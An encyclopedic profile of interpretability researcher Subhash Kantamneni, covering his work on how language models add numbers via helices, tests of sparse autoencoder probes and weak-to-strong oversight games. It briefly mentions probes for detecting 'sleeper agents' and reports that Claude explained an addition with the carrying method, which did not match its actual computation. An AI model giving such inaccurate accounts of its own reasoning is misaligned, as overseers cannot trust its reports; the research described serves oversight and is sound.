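# Subhash Kantamneni: research on interpretability and AI oversight at MIT and Anthropic

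## Education, mentors and present position

Subhash Kantamneni is an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Most of his work is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. He has also worked on oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. He earned a Master of Engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025, advised by the physicist Max Tegmark, and was at Anthropic by May 2026.

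Four papers make up the core of Kantamneni's work. He and Tegmark worked out how language models add two numbers. With four colleagues, he tested whether sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, help with a practical task, and they found that simpler methods did as well or better. With three coauthors, he measured how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The most recent paper, which has twenty authors, presents a way of translating a model's internal numbers into English.

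### From nuclear physics to language models

His first papers applied machine learning to physics. In *NuCLR*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict measurable properties of atomic nuclei, such as their radius and the energy that binds them together. Kantamneni was the fourth of the five authors, all at MIT's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions. The network receives the numbers of protons and neutrons only as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 50 is even or that 51 comes after it. Each label is represented by a list of 1,024 numbers, which starts out random and is adjusted during training. When the authors projected the lists for neutrons onto a few dimensions, they found that even and odd numbers had separated, and that the even numbers formed chains with breaks at the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics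 (28, 50 and 82 among them), where a shell of the nucleus fills up. By the end of training the chains had become three-dimensional spirals, which the authors could not yet explain. Spirals of numbers also appear in Kantamneni's work on addition, which studies a very different kind of network.

The network was a modest advance in predicting binding energy. Its typical error was 130 kiloelectronvolts, compared with about 140 for the best earlier machine-learning model and 300 for the best traditional one. Kitouni and colleagues cared at least as much about being able to recognise textbook physics inside it. They had given it a head start by training it to predict deviations from a standard formula for binding energy, not the energies themselves. Without the formula, the final lists were much the same, but the shells emerged less clearly early in training. *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI*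 (2026) applies a version of the design to the charge radii of nuclei and to B(E2), a transition strength that indicates how far protons and neutrons move collectively.

Kantamneni also spent time at MIT's Plasma Science and Fusion Center, where he was the fourth of nine authors on *Enhancing predictive capabilities in fusion burning plasmas through surrogate-based optimization* (Rodriguez-Fernandez, Howard and colleagues, 2023), a paper about predicting the temperature and density inside a fusion reactor. These predictions take a lot of computation, because finding the steady state of a plasma may require hundreds or thousands of turbulence simulations at each radius. The team fit a quick-to-run statistical model to the simulations already done and used it to choose the next one to run. This shortens the search, but the final prediction still comes from the full simulation.

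By 2024 he was leading papers, with Tegmark and another MIT researcher, Ziming Liu, as co-authors. In *OptPDE* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), they searched for integrable partial differential equations, which are rare and prized by physicists. Their program adjusts an equation's coefficients to maximise the number of quantities that stay constant as the system evolves. It found four families of equations. One was already known, and the other three, each with at least one conserved quantity, were new as far as the researchers knew. The researchers left it to human scientists to verify and analyse what the program proposes.

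In the same year the three wrote *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* for a workshop at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It is about the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The direction of their question had changed, since the physics is elementary and fully understood, and they were now studying how a neural network handles it.

That is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network represents and computes by studying its internals. Tegmark's group at MIT had already worked in the field. For example, Tegmark and Wes Gurnee had studied how language models represent space and time.

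The raw material of such work is easy to describe. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, and such a list is an activation. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, a layer does not overwrite the list that it receives. It computes something from that list and from the lists for earlier tokens, and adds the result:

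*h* after the layer = *h* before the layer + what the layer computed

This running list, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds, is the residual stream.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activation. For example, to test whether a model's activations encode the presence of the phrase "living room", researchers run the model on passages with and without the phrase and save the activation *h* at the last token of each. They then fit a list of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is near 1 for passages with the phrase and near 0 for the others, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new passages, the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to alter the activation and check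 whether the model's output changes accordingly, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for addition.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers have used probes to detect quantities relevant to safety and to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when given a hidden signal. The plain probe of the last paragraph, which statisticians call logistic regression, is also a good baseline, which is a simpler existing method that a new method must beat to be worth using.

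### Two weeks in Neel Nanda's stream

Much of Kantamneni's work on probes began outside his degree, in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Each mentor's group is called a "stream". MATS's *Sam Marks* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors in the first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022. The cohort spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley, where the fellows did independent research under their mentors and attended seminars. Kantamneni joined later, and the work that made his name in interpretability started on a much shorter schedule than that cohort's.

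The two-week research sprint was in the stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who proposed the project on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active units from a large set. Researchers hope that each unit means something a person could name. If so, the units should be good inputs for probes, and the purpose of the sprint was to find out whether they are.

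Kantamneni worked with Joshua Engels, an MIT graduate student who had already written on sparse autoencoders with Tegmark, and the two contributed equally. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who was first author on the papers that introduced the Gated and JumpReLU designs of sparse autoencoder, mentored them as a teaching assistant. These roles are described in the LessWrong post where Kantamneni and Engels first reported their results. They must have published it between October 2024, when Anthropic released the small study they were responding to, and February 2025, when the full paper appeared.

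Two of the people guiding the project had therefore helped to build the kind of tool that it tested. Nanda was a co-author on two further designs, and the main experiments used Rajamanoharan's JumpReLU autoencoders. Researchers with a stake in a method might judge it leniently, and the original post did conclude that sparse autoencoders were a useful addition to the toolkit. Kantamneni and his colleagues, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan, reversed that verdict in the paper, which used more datasets and stronger baselines. The negative result may have other flaws, but hostility to the tool is unlikely to explain it.

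Kantamneni also worked on the paper with mentors from both parts of his training. The post's account of the sprint does not include Tegmark, but he is an author of the paper, and the acknowledgements include both his group and Nanda's stream. Kantamneni and Engels co-led the project and wrote the text. Nanda was the primary senior author and guided the project, while Rajamanoharan and Tegmark advised and edited.

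### The thesis, and Anthropic

*Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (Kantamneni, 2025), his Master of Engineering thesis in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, combines this work with two other projects. It is dated May 2025, and he submitted it on 23 June. His adviser was Tegmark, a physicist, which makes sense given the earlier papers.

The thesis has three parts. In the first, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers as helices and add by manipulating them. Kantamneni's abstract calls this the first representation-level explanation of mathematical reasoning in language models. "Mathematical reasoning" is a broad term for it, since the evidence concerns addition in mid-sized models. The second part studies sparse autoencoders, which sometimes beat the baselines but not consistently.

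The last part is on scalable oversight, meaning methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise stronger AI systems. A supervisor who is better at a task than the system doing it can check the work directly. Once the system is better, the supervisor needs a procedure that makes good work easier to recognise than to produce, or bad work harder to hide. Kantamneni and his co-authors used four games ("Mafia", "Debate", "Backdoor Code" and "Wargames") to measure how the success of oversight changes with the models' general ability. They then worked out in theory when it helps to nest oversight, so that a supervised system goes on to supervise a stronger one. This part doesn't require reading activations, because its data are the results of games played by the models.

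All three parts of the thesis also exist as joint papers, so its "we" reflects real collaboration. ML Anthology's bibliography page *Kantamneni, Subhash* lists the addition paper at a 2025 ICLR workshop, with Kantamneni and Tegmark as its only authors. The sparse autoencoder paper appeared at the main ICML conference that year. The oversight paper appeared at NeurIPS, the third of the large machine-learning conferences, with authors listed in the order Engels, David Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark. Engels also co-authored the sparse autoencoder paper.

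Shortly before his thesis was due, Kantamneni seems to have been planning a doctorate. SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a contributor's profile dated 26 April 2025 on a Singapore government site, describes him as a master's student under Tegmark, interested in mechanistic interpretability and in alignment, which it explains as the question of how to control AI systems and align them with human values. It adds that the University of California, Berkeley, had recently accepted him into its PhD programme in electrical engineering and computer science.

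Just over a year later his affiliation was Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* on 7 May 2026 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. They developed it because activations hold a great deal of information about what a model is doing but, as "lists of raw numbers", mean nothing to a human reader.

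Kantamneni is the paper's corresponding author and one of three equal first authors, with Kit Fraser-Taliente and Euan Ong. The three are listed alphabetically, so his second place doesn't reflect how much he contributed. Fraser-Taliente invented the method as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with independently proposing a similar design in 2023. By the time the paper came out, Anthropic had already used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

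## How language models add numbers

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark asked whether a transformer that learns to predict the motion of a weight on a spring uses a known method or "alien physics" that people would struggle to decipher. They trained small transformers to predict the next position and velocity from a series of earlier ones. Three textbook numerical methods can do this, and each computes its own intermediate quantity, so the researchers looked for those quantities in the activations. They set four criteria: a probe can recover the quantity, models that encode it better also predict better, the quantity accounts for most of the variation in some activation, and changing it changes the prediction as the method implies. The matrix exponential method, which uses a single 2×2 matrix to turn the current position and velocity into the next, did better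 than the other two on all four. When the researchers replaced an activation with one rebuilt from that matrix alone, 18 of 25 transformers still did better than guessing. The transformers may also have used other methods, and the evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied a similar approach to models trained on general text. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B, all with between six and eight billion parameters. They tested each model on all 10,000 problems *a* + *b* with both numbers from 0 to 99. Each number and each answer is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once, without written working. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, despite Llama's higher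 score, because GPT-J's internal design is simpler.

### Numbers on a helix

They first ran GPT-J on each integer from 0 to 360, recorded the residual stream after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different periods. Strong waves appeared at periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods make sense in base ten, where the last digit repeats every ten numbers and odd and even numbers alternate. The activations also had a component that rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99 and jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

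Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the waves and the line in one formula for the activation on the token *a*:

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with one cosine and one sine for each of *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, completing one turn each time the number increases by *T*. One circle and the linear term *a* would give an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. Four circles sharing one linear term give what the authors call a generalised helix. The matrix *C*, which they fitted by regression, turns these nine values into a full activation of 4,096 numbers.

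Kantamneni and Tegmark relied partly on judgement in choosing the periods. They chose 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because they expected powers of ten to matter. The wave of period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, and they kept it because it proved useful in later tests.

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so the researchers tested this with activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run of a model with one from another run and observing the output. Suppose the model first processes 27 + 45, and the researchers save its activation on the token 27. They then run the model on 31 + 45, replace the activation on 31 with the saved one, and measure how much this raises the logit of 72, the raw score the model assigns to 72 as a possible next token. At the best layer, the logit rose by an average of 8.34 over 100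 such pairs.

Next they patched in the helix's approximation of the saved activation, which produced a rise of 7.21, about 86% of the full effect. The main baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. With nine dimensions, the same number as the helix, PCA produced a rise of 6.13. A polynomial with nine terms produced a rise of 3.09.

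Several checks supported the result. The helix still outperformed PCA when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, patching in the helix no longer had a useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

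On other tasks the helix was less impressive. The numbers below are again rises in the logit of the right answer.

| Task | Full activation | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

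The helix loses a third of the effect even in the last task, where the model only has to repeat *a*. Kantamneni and Tegmark accepted that number activations probably contain structure that the helix misses, and they drew a firm conclusion only about addition.

### The Clock algorithm

Circles are useful for addition because adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. To add 27 and 45 on the circle of period 10, where each step is 36°, we add 252° and 180°. The sum is 432°, which is equivalent to 72°, the angle of the number 72 on that circle. On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 27 is at 97.2° and 45 is at 162°. Their sum, 259.2°, is again the angle of 72.

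Neither circle would be enough alone. The first puts 72 at the same point as 62 and 82, because they share a last digit. The second separates these numbers, but it puts 72 only 3.6° from 71 and 73, so a small error would give the wrong answer.

Neel Nanda, Kantamneni's mentor at MATS, had described this procedure with colleagues in 2023, in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Others later named it the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J, with 28 layers and no special training in arithmetic, does much the same thing. Its layers contain attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The proposed steps are:

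1. GPT-J represents *a* and *b* as helices on their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for *a* + *b*, with some help from attention heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, use that helix to raise the logit of the answer.

For the second step, 20 of the 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly carried the helices for *a* and *b*, five carried the helix for the sum, and four carried both. The third step was tested by patching helices into the last token. At some layers, the nine-term helix for *a* + *b* worked better than a PCA with 27 dimensions.

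The division at layer 19 appeared in both the outputs and inputs of the MLPs. GPT-J still answered 80% of prompts correctly when the authors left only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, unchanged and held the rest at their average values. In the earlier layers, the inputs to these neurons varied mainly with *a* and *b* separately, and in the later layers with *a* + *b*. Replacing those inputs with fitted waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus linear terms preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

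Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether numbers could be added using the straight line in GPT-J's activations instead of trigonometry. They fitted a line to the model's number representations and added along it. The fit was excellent (*R*² = 0.997), but for sums below 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that even small errors can give the wrong answer, whereas on the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart.

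GPT-J's mistakes support the same conclusion. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry the one would also make an answer 10 too low, but those errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. The final logits, however, rise and fall with a period of 10, so 62 and 82 also score well when the answer is 72. A general bias towards smaller numbers makes 62 the more likely mistake.

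The third step has a gap in it. The activations contain sines and cosines, not angles, and to combine them a model would need an identity such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This requires multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. They showed that helices for *a* and *b* go into the middle layers and a helix for the sum comes out, and they inferred the steps in between. This inference could be wrong, because researchers had already found a different procedure, the "Pizza" algorithm, in some one-layer transformers that also represent numbers on circles.

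The account is also weakest for Llama, the best of the three models at addition. Llama's helix for *a* passed the patching test, but its helix for *a* + *b* fitted the last token considerably worse than in the other two models. The authors suspected that the cause was Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the activation. These might allow algorithms that GPT-J lacks. Models such as Gemma-2-9B, which split numbers into digits, must need another procedure to combine the digits. In his Alignment Forum post about the paper, signed Subhash, Kantamneni was more cautious than the paper's title and thought it likely that language models use several algorithms "coupled together".

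### A bag of heuristics

Four months before the addition paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models use no real algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which the addition paper also studied, along with two Llama3 models, and used activation patching down to single neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. Each seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron fires on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The answer comes from the combined effect of many such rules, not from any one of them. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

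Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists these as ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical operands and a type that promotes several possible results of a division. To test the types, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and it fell further on problems that matched the type's rule than on other problems. They considered earlier evidence that models use Fourier features to add numbers a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

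The two accounts overlap. A neuron that fires when the sum leaves remainder 2 after division by 5 is a heuristic in one and part of the period-5 circle in the other. They differ on how the neurons are organised. If the Clock account is right, the neurons should fall into groups by period, and each group should compute an angle. A bag of heuristics has no such order, and it can include rules, such as the one for identical operands, that don't obviously fit the Clock account. Kantamneni and Tegmark conceded that some of the neurons in Llama3-8B looked unlike any they had found in GPT-J. Part of the dispute may come from studying different models, though Nikankin and colleagues reported similar results for GPT-J.

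Anthropic's researchers described a third version in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a unit that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match what the researchers had seen.

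The last-digit path does the same job as the circle of period 10, and the rough estimate resembles the linear term and the circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected a trigonometric identity, but the Anthropic team found what they called a lookup table, a memorised fact about 6 and 9. The unit for 6 plus 9 was also active when no sum was written out, as when Claude predicted the year of a journal citation from its volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the unit for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

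### Later work on the helix

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. It studies Llama-3.1-8B, the model for which the evidence for the Clock had been weakest. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to go round a circle of twelve months.

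Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4, the outputs of each group add up to a vector pointing to the angle for 22 on that group's circle. Many of these neurons could be taken for heuristics on their own (one fires only when two even numbers make an even sum), but the grouping is expected under the Clock account.

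This work also partly fills the gap in the third step. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one of their two readings from the first number and the other from the second, then multiply them. If this is right, the gated MLPs that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected of favouring other algorithms may be well suited to a version of the algorithm the two researchers proposed. The pattern is less clear for plain addition, where all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings.

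Feucht and colleagues criticise the helix paper and others for concentrating on the geometry of numbers without showing how models compute with it. This criticism is fair for the step that combines the two numbers but less fair for the rest, since Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test attention heads, MLPs and single neurons.

A different challenge concerns the Fourier analysis at the start of the helix paper. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's representations. Fu and colleagues also proved that such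 waves are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of probe to work. The waves alone are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. The helix paper doesn't depend on them, because its argument relies on patching.

It is less clear how far the mechanism extends. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers below 100, and they had seen GPT-J's representation change at 100. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions and identifies a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account of ten-digit sums in which answers tend to be off by one because noise disturbs a carry signal. Kantamneni and Tegmark had ruled out carrying as the source of GPT-J's errors, but it may matter a good deal in longer sums.

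*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the addition circuit in Llama as a truly general algorithm, and as a reason to trust the model on examples it has not seen. This seems too generous, because in experiments from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits despite better periodic features. Even with small numbers, Llama can compute the right sum and still give the wrong answer. When Feucht and colleagues used patching to study questions about months that Llama got wrong, they found that it had computed the right sum in 63% of interventions. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it could compute 30 but fail to convert that to June.

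## Whether sparse autoencoders make better probes

Kantamneni and Engels expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make better probes. Their first post seemed to support this, but the paper reported the opposite a few months later.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is called a latent, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each latent that fires, scaled by the latent's value. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, which is to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

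‖*h* − (*b* + *Dz*)‖² + λ · Ω(*z*)

The squared term is the error in the rebuilt activation. *D* stores the directions, and *b* is an offset. Ω(*z*) penalises using too many latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The formula doesn't specify what a latent should mean, so researchers work that out afterwards from the text on which it fires. In their lay summary, Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of "the quick brown fox jumps over a lazy dog", which might activate latents for animals, colours, movements and pangrams.

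They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model whose activations have about 3,500 numbers, and with SAEs that Google had released for it. The widest SAE had about a million latents. In the version used for the first experiments, an average of 193 of them fired on each token.

A sparse autoencoder loses some information when it rebuilds an activation, so with plenty of clean data, a probe on the original activation should do at least as well as one on the latents. Kantamneni and Engels hoped that latents would help in harder conditions. With 20 examples and an activation of 3,500 numbers, a probe can separate the two classes in many ways, most of which will fail on new text. If one latent already represents the property, the probe only has to find that latent. Wrong labels should also do less harm, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit the errors.

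### "Absolutely something!"

For their first post, "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", Kantamneni and Engels collected over 60 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a message is spam. They trained probes on between 2 and 1,024 examples, using the 100 latents that differed most between the classes. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

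Across datasets and training sizes, the SAE probes beat the best of five baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. Their largest wins and losses both came at small training sizes.

SAE probes looked even better when the training labels were noisy. When Subhash and Josh flipped 30% of the labels, SAE probes beat logistic regression on at least 40% of the datasets, and at higher noise levels they won on more than 60%. They found no advantage for SAE probes when one class was rare or when the test data differed in kind from the training data. They therefore recommended SAE probes mainly for scarce or corrupted data.

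### The quiver of arrows

For the paper, the team expanded the collection to 113 datasets. Some posed deliberately hard tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Kantamneni cleaned most of the datasets and ran the baselines, while Engels ran the SAE probes and devised the main test.

Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe as follows:

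1. Run Gemma on every prompt and save the activation at the last token, after layer 20.
2. Pass the activation through the SAE's encoder to get the value of every latent.
3. For each latent, compare its average value on the positive and negative training examples.
4. Keep the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences, and fit a logistic regression to them.

They had five baselines, all using the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each.

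Engels called his test the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner has a set of methods (the quiver) and picks whichever does best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. The researchers record that method's AUC on separate test data. They then add the SAE probes to the set, let the practitioner pick again, and record the new test AUC. The difference is what SAE probes are worth to someone who already has the baselines:

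gain = test AUC of the pick with SAE probes available − test AUC of the pick without them

The practitioner chooses without seeing the test data, because someone who tries many SAEs and reports whichever scores highest on the test set will find some winners by luck.

With ample, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The loss came entirely from those 14 tasks, because on the other 99 the procedure picked the same baseline it would have picked without SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one will do well in validation by chance. They therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

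SAE probes brought no average gain under the harder conditions either, at any tested number of training examples (2 to 1,024) or share of positive examples (5% to 95%). With very few examples, the procedure often picked an SAE probe, but mainly because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

They couldn't use the quiver for label noise because the validation labels were corrupted too, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but not on average. The post had used an SAE with a million latents for this test and the paper used one with 16,000, which may explain part of the reversal. In the fourth condition, a shift between training and test data, logistic regression usually generalised better on the eight datasets they used.

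The team repeated every condition except the shift in data on Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs from another group, and got the same overall result in each. A few datasets favoured SAEs more clearly on Llama than on Gemma. The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

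In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh describe how some of the early wins for SAE probes disappeared. They had been excited that SAE probes beat the baseline on several very noisy datasets, but they had been taking the highest test scores. When they had to choose between the SAE probe and the baseline using validation data, they could not reliably tell which was better.

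### Pooling over tokens

Anthropic's small study of October 2024 found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one synthetic dataset about bioweapons. Unlike the paper's main experiments, it took each latent's highest value across all tokens in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

The baseline, however, still saw only the last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the whole prompt by taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations, but this works poorly, because a single position in an activation need not mean anything. Engels built a better one, with two learned lists of weights, *q* and *v*:

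score = Σₜ softmaxₜ(*x*ₜ · *q*) × (*x*ₜ · *v*)

Here *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. The weights *q* determine how much each token counts, and *v* determines what the probe reads from it. When both SAE probes and baseline probes could use either the last token or the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Jack Gallifant and colleagues had also reported that SAE probes beat baselines, using pooled latents converted to ones and zeros. Kantamneni's team tried the conversion and got worse results. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that stronger baselines reduce the apparent advantage, but they don't think this settles the disagreement. Settling it would require running both methods with the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier.

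### Living rooms and bad grammar

One of the 113 tasks is to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent does this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. In their first post, Subhash and Josh had attributed a similar failure to the SAEs' training text, which was mostly English.

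Kantamneni tested whether the SAE probes were failing because they relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, he had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on two tasks, by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering task, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in test data. The descriptions were also not always a good guide. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, yet that latent scored slightly higher on the French sentences than the living-room latent did.

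SAEs did better with CoLA, a well-known dataset of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Engels found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". The team had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check by human judges.

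Logistic regression also found this kind of labelling error, so an SAE wasn't necessary. But on the sentences where the models' answer contradicted the label, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents, with logistic regression well behind. Subhash and Josh had suggested in the first post that a single latent can't be fitted to bad labels, which would explain the difference. The advantage is narrow, because the three classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences. The latent must therefore have lost on the correctly labelled sentences roughly what it gained on the others.

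A similar thing happened with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. The best latent fired mostly on full stops, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended with one. They thought only an SAE could have exposed this flaw until Neel Nanda suggested running the ordinary probe over a large body of text. The tokens it scored highest were also mostly punctuation.

### Kantamneni and Engels's view

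Subhash and Josh were disappointed by the outcome. "We really wanted SAEs to win!", they write in the follow-up post. Promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and they came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution in itself.

They see little evidence so far that SAEs are useful in their current form, and they think the main way to find out whether an interpretability method works is to test it on practical tasks. They are sceptical of measuring progress by how well an SAE reconstructs activations, since better reconstruction had not led to better probes. They would like to see SAEs trained directly for interpretability or practical performance, even if reconstruction suffers a little.

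They don't advise researchers to give up on SAEs, since many scientific advances took years to prove useful. They consider it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version, as long as nobody treats its promise as evidence about current SAEs. They think the best current case for SAEs is in work like the dataset checks. Baselines could find the same flaws, but browsing latents that already had descriptions was much easier. An SAE might also reveal a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal, which their baseline method would probably miss. A benchmark that gave researchers a short time to investigate many such problems might therefore favour SAEs.

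### Would an ideal SAE pass?

Demian Till, commenting on the follow-up post, doubted that even a perfect SAE would do well in this test. Even if an SAE found every feature a model represents at some layer and reconstructed the layer's activations perfectly, it could still lose if the model had no feature for the task, or if the task depended on more features than the SAE probe was allowed to use. An ordinary probe could combine hundreds of weak clues. Till concluded that the results were little evidence about the main use of SAEs, discovering things researchers are not already looking for.

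The paper concedes part of this, saying that even a model's "true" representations might give a probe only a mild advantage. A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post also agreed that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery. But the commenter had hoped for more, and thought SAEs would be much less useful in practice if they captured a model's own concepts but not the ones people care about.

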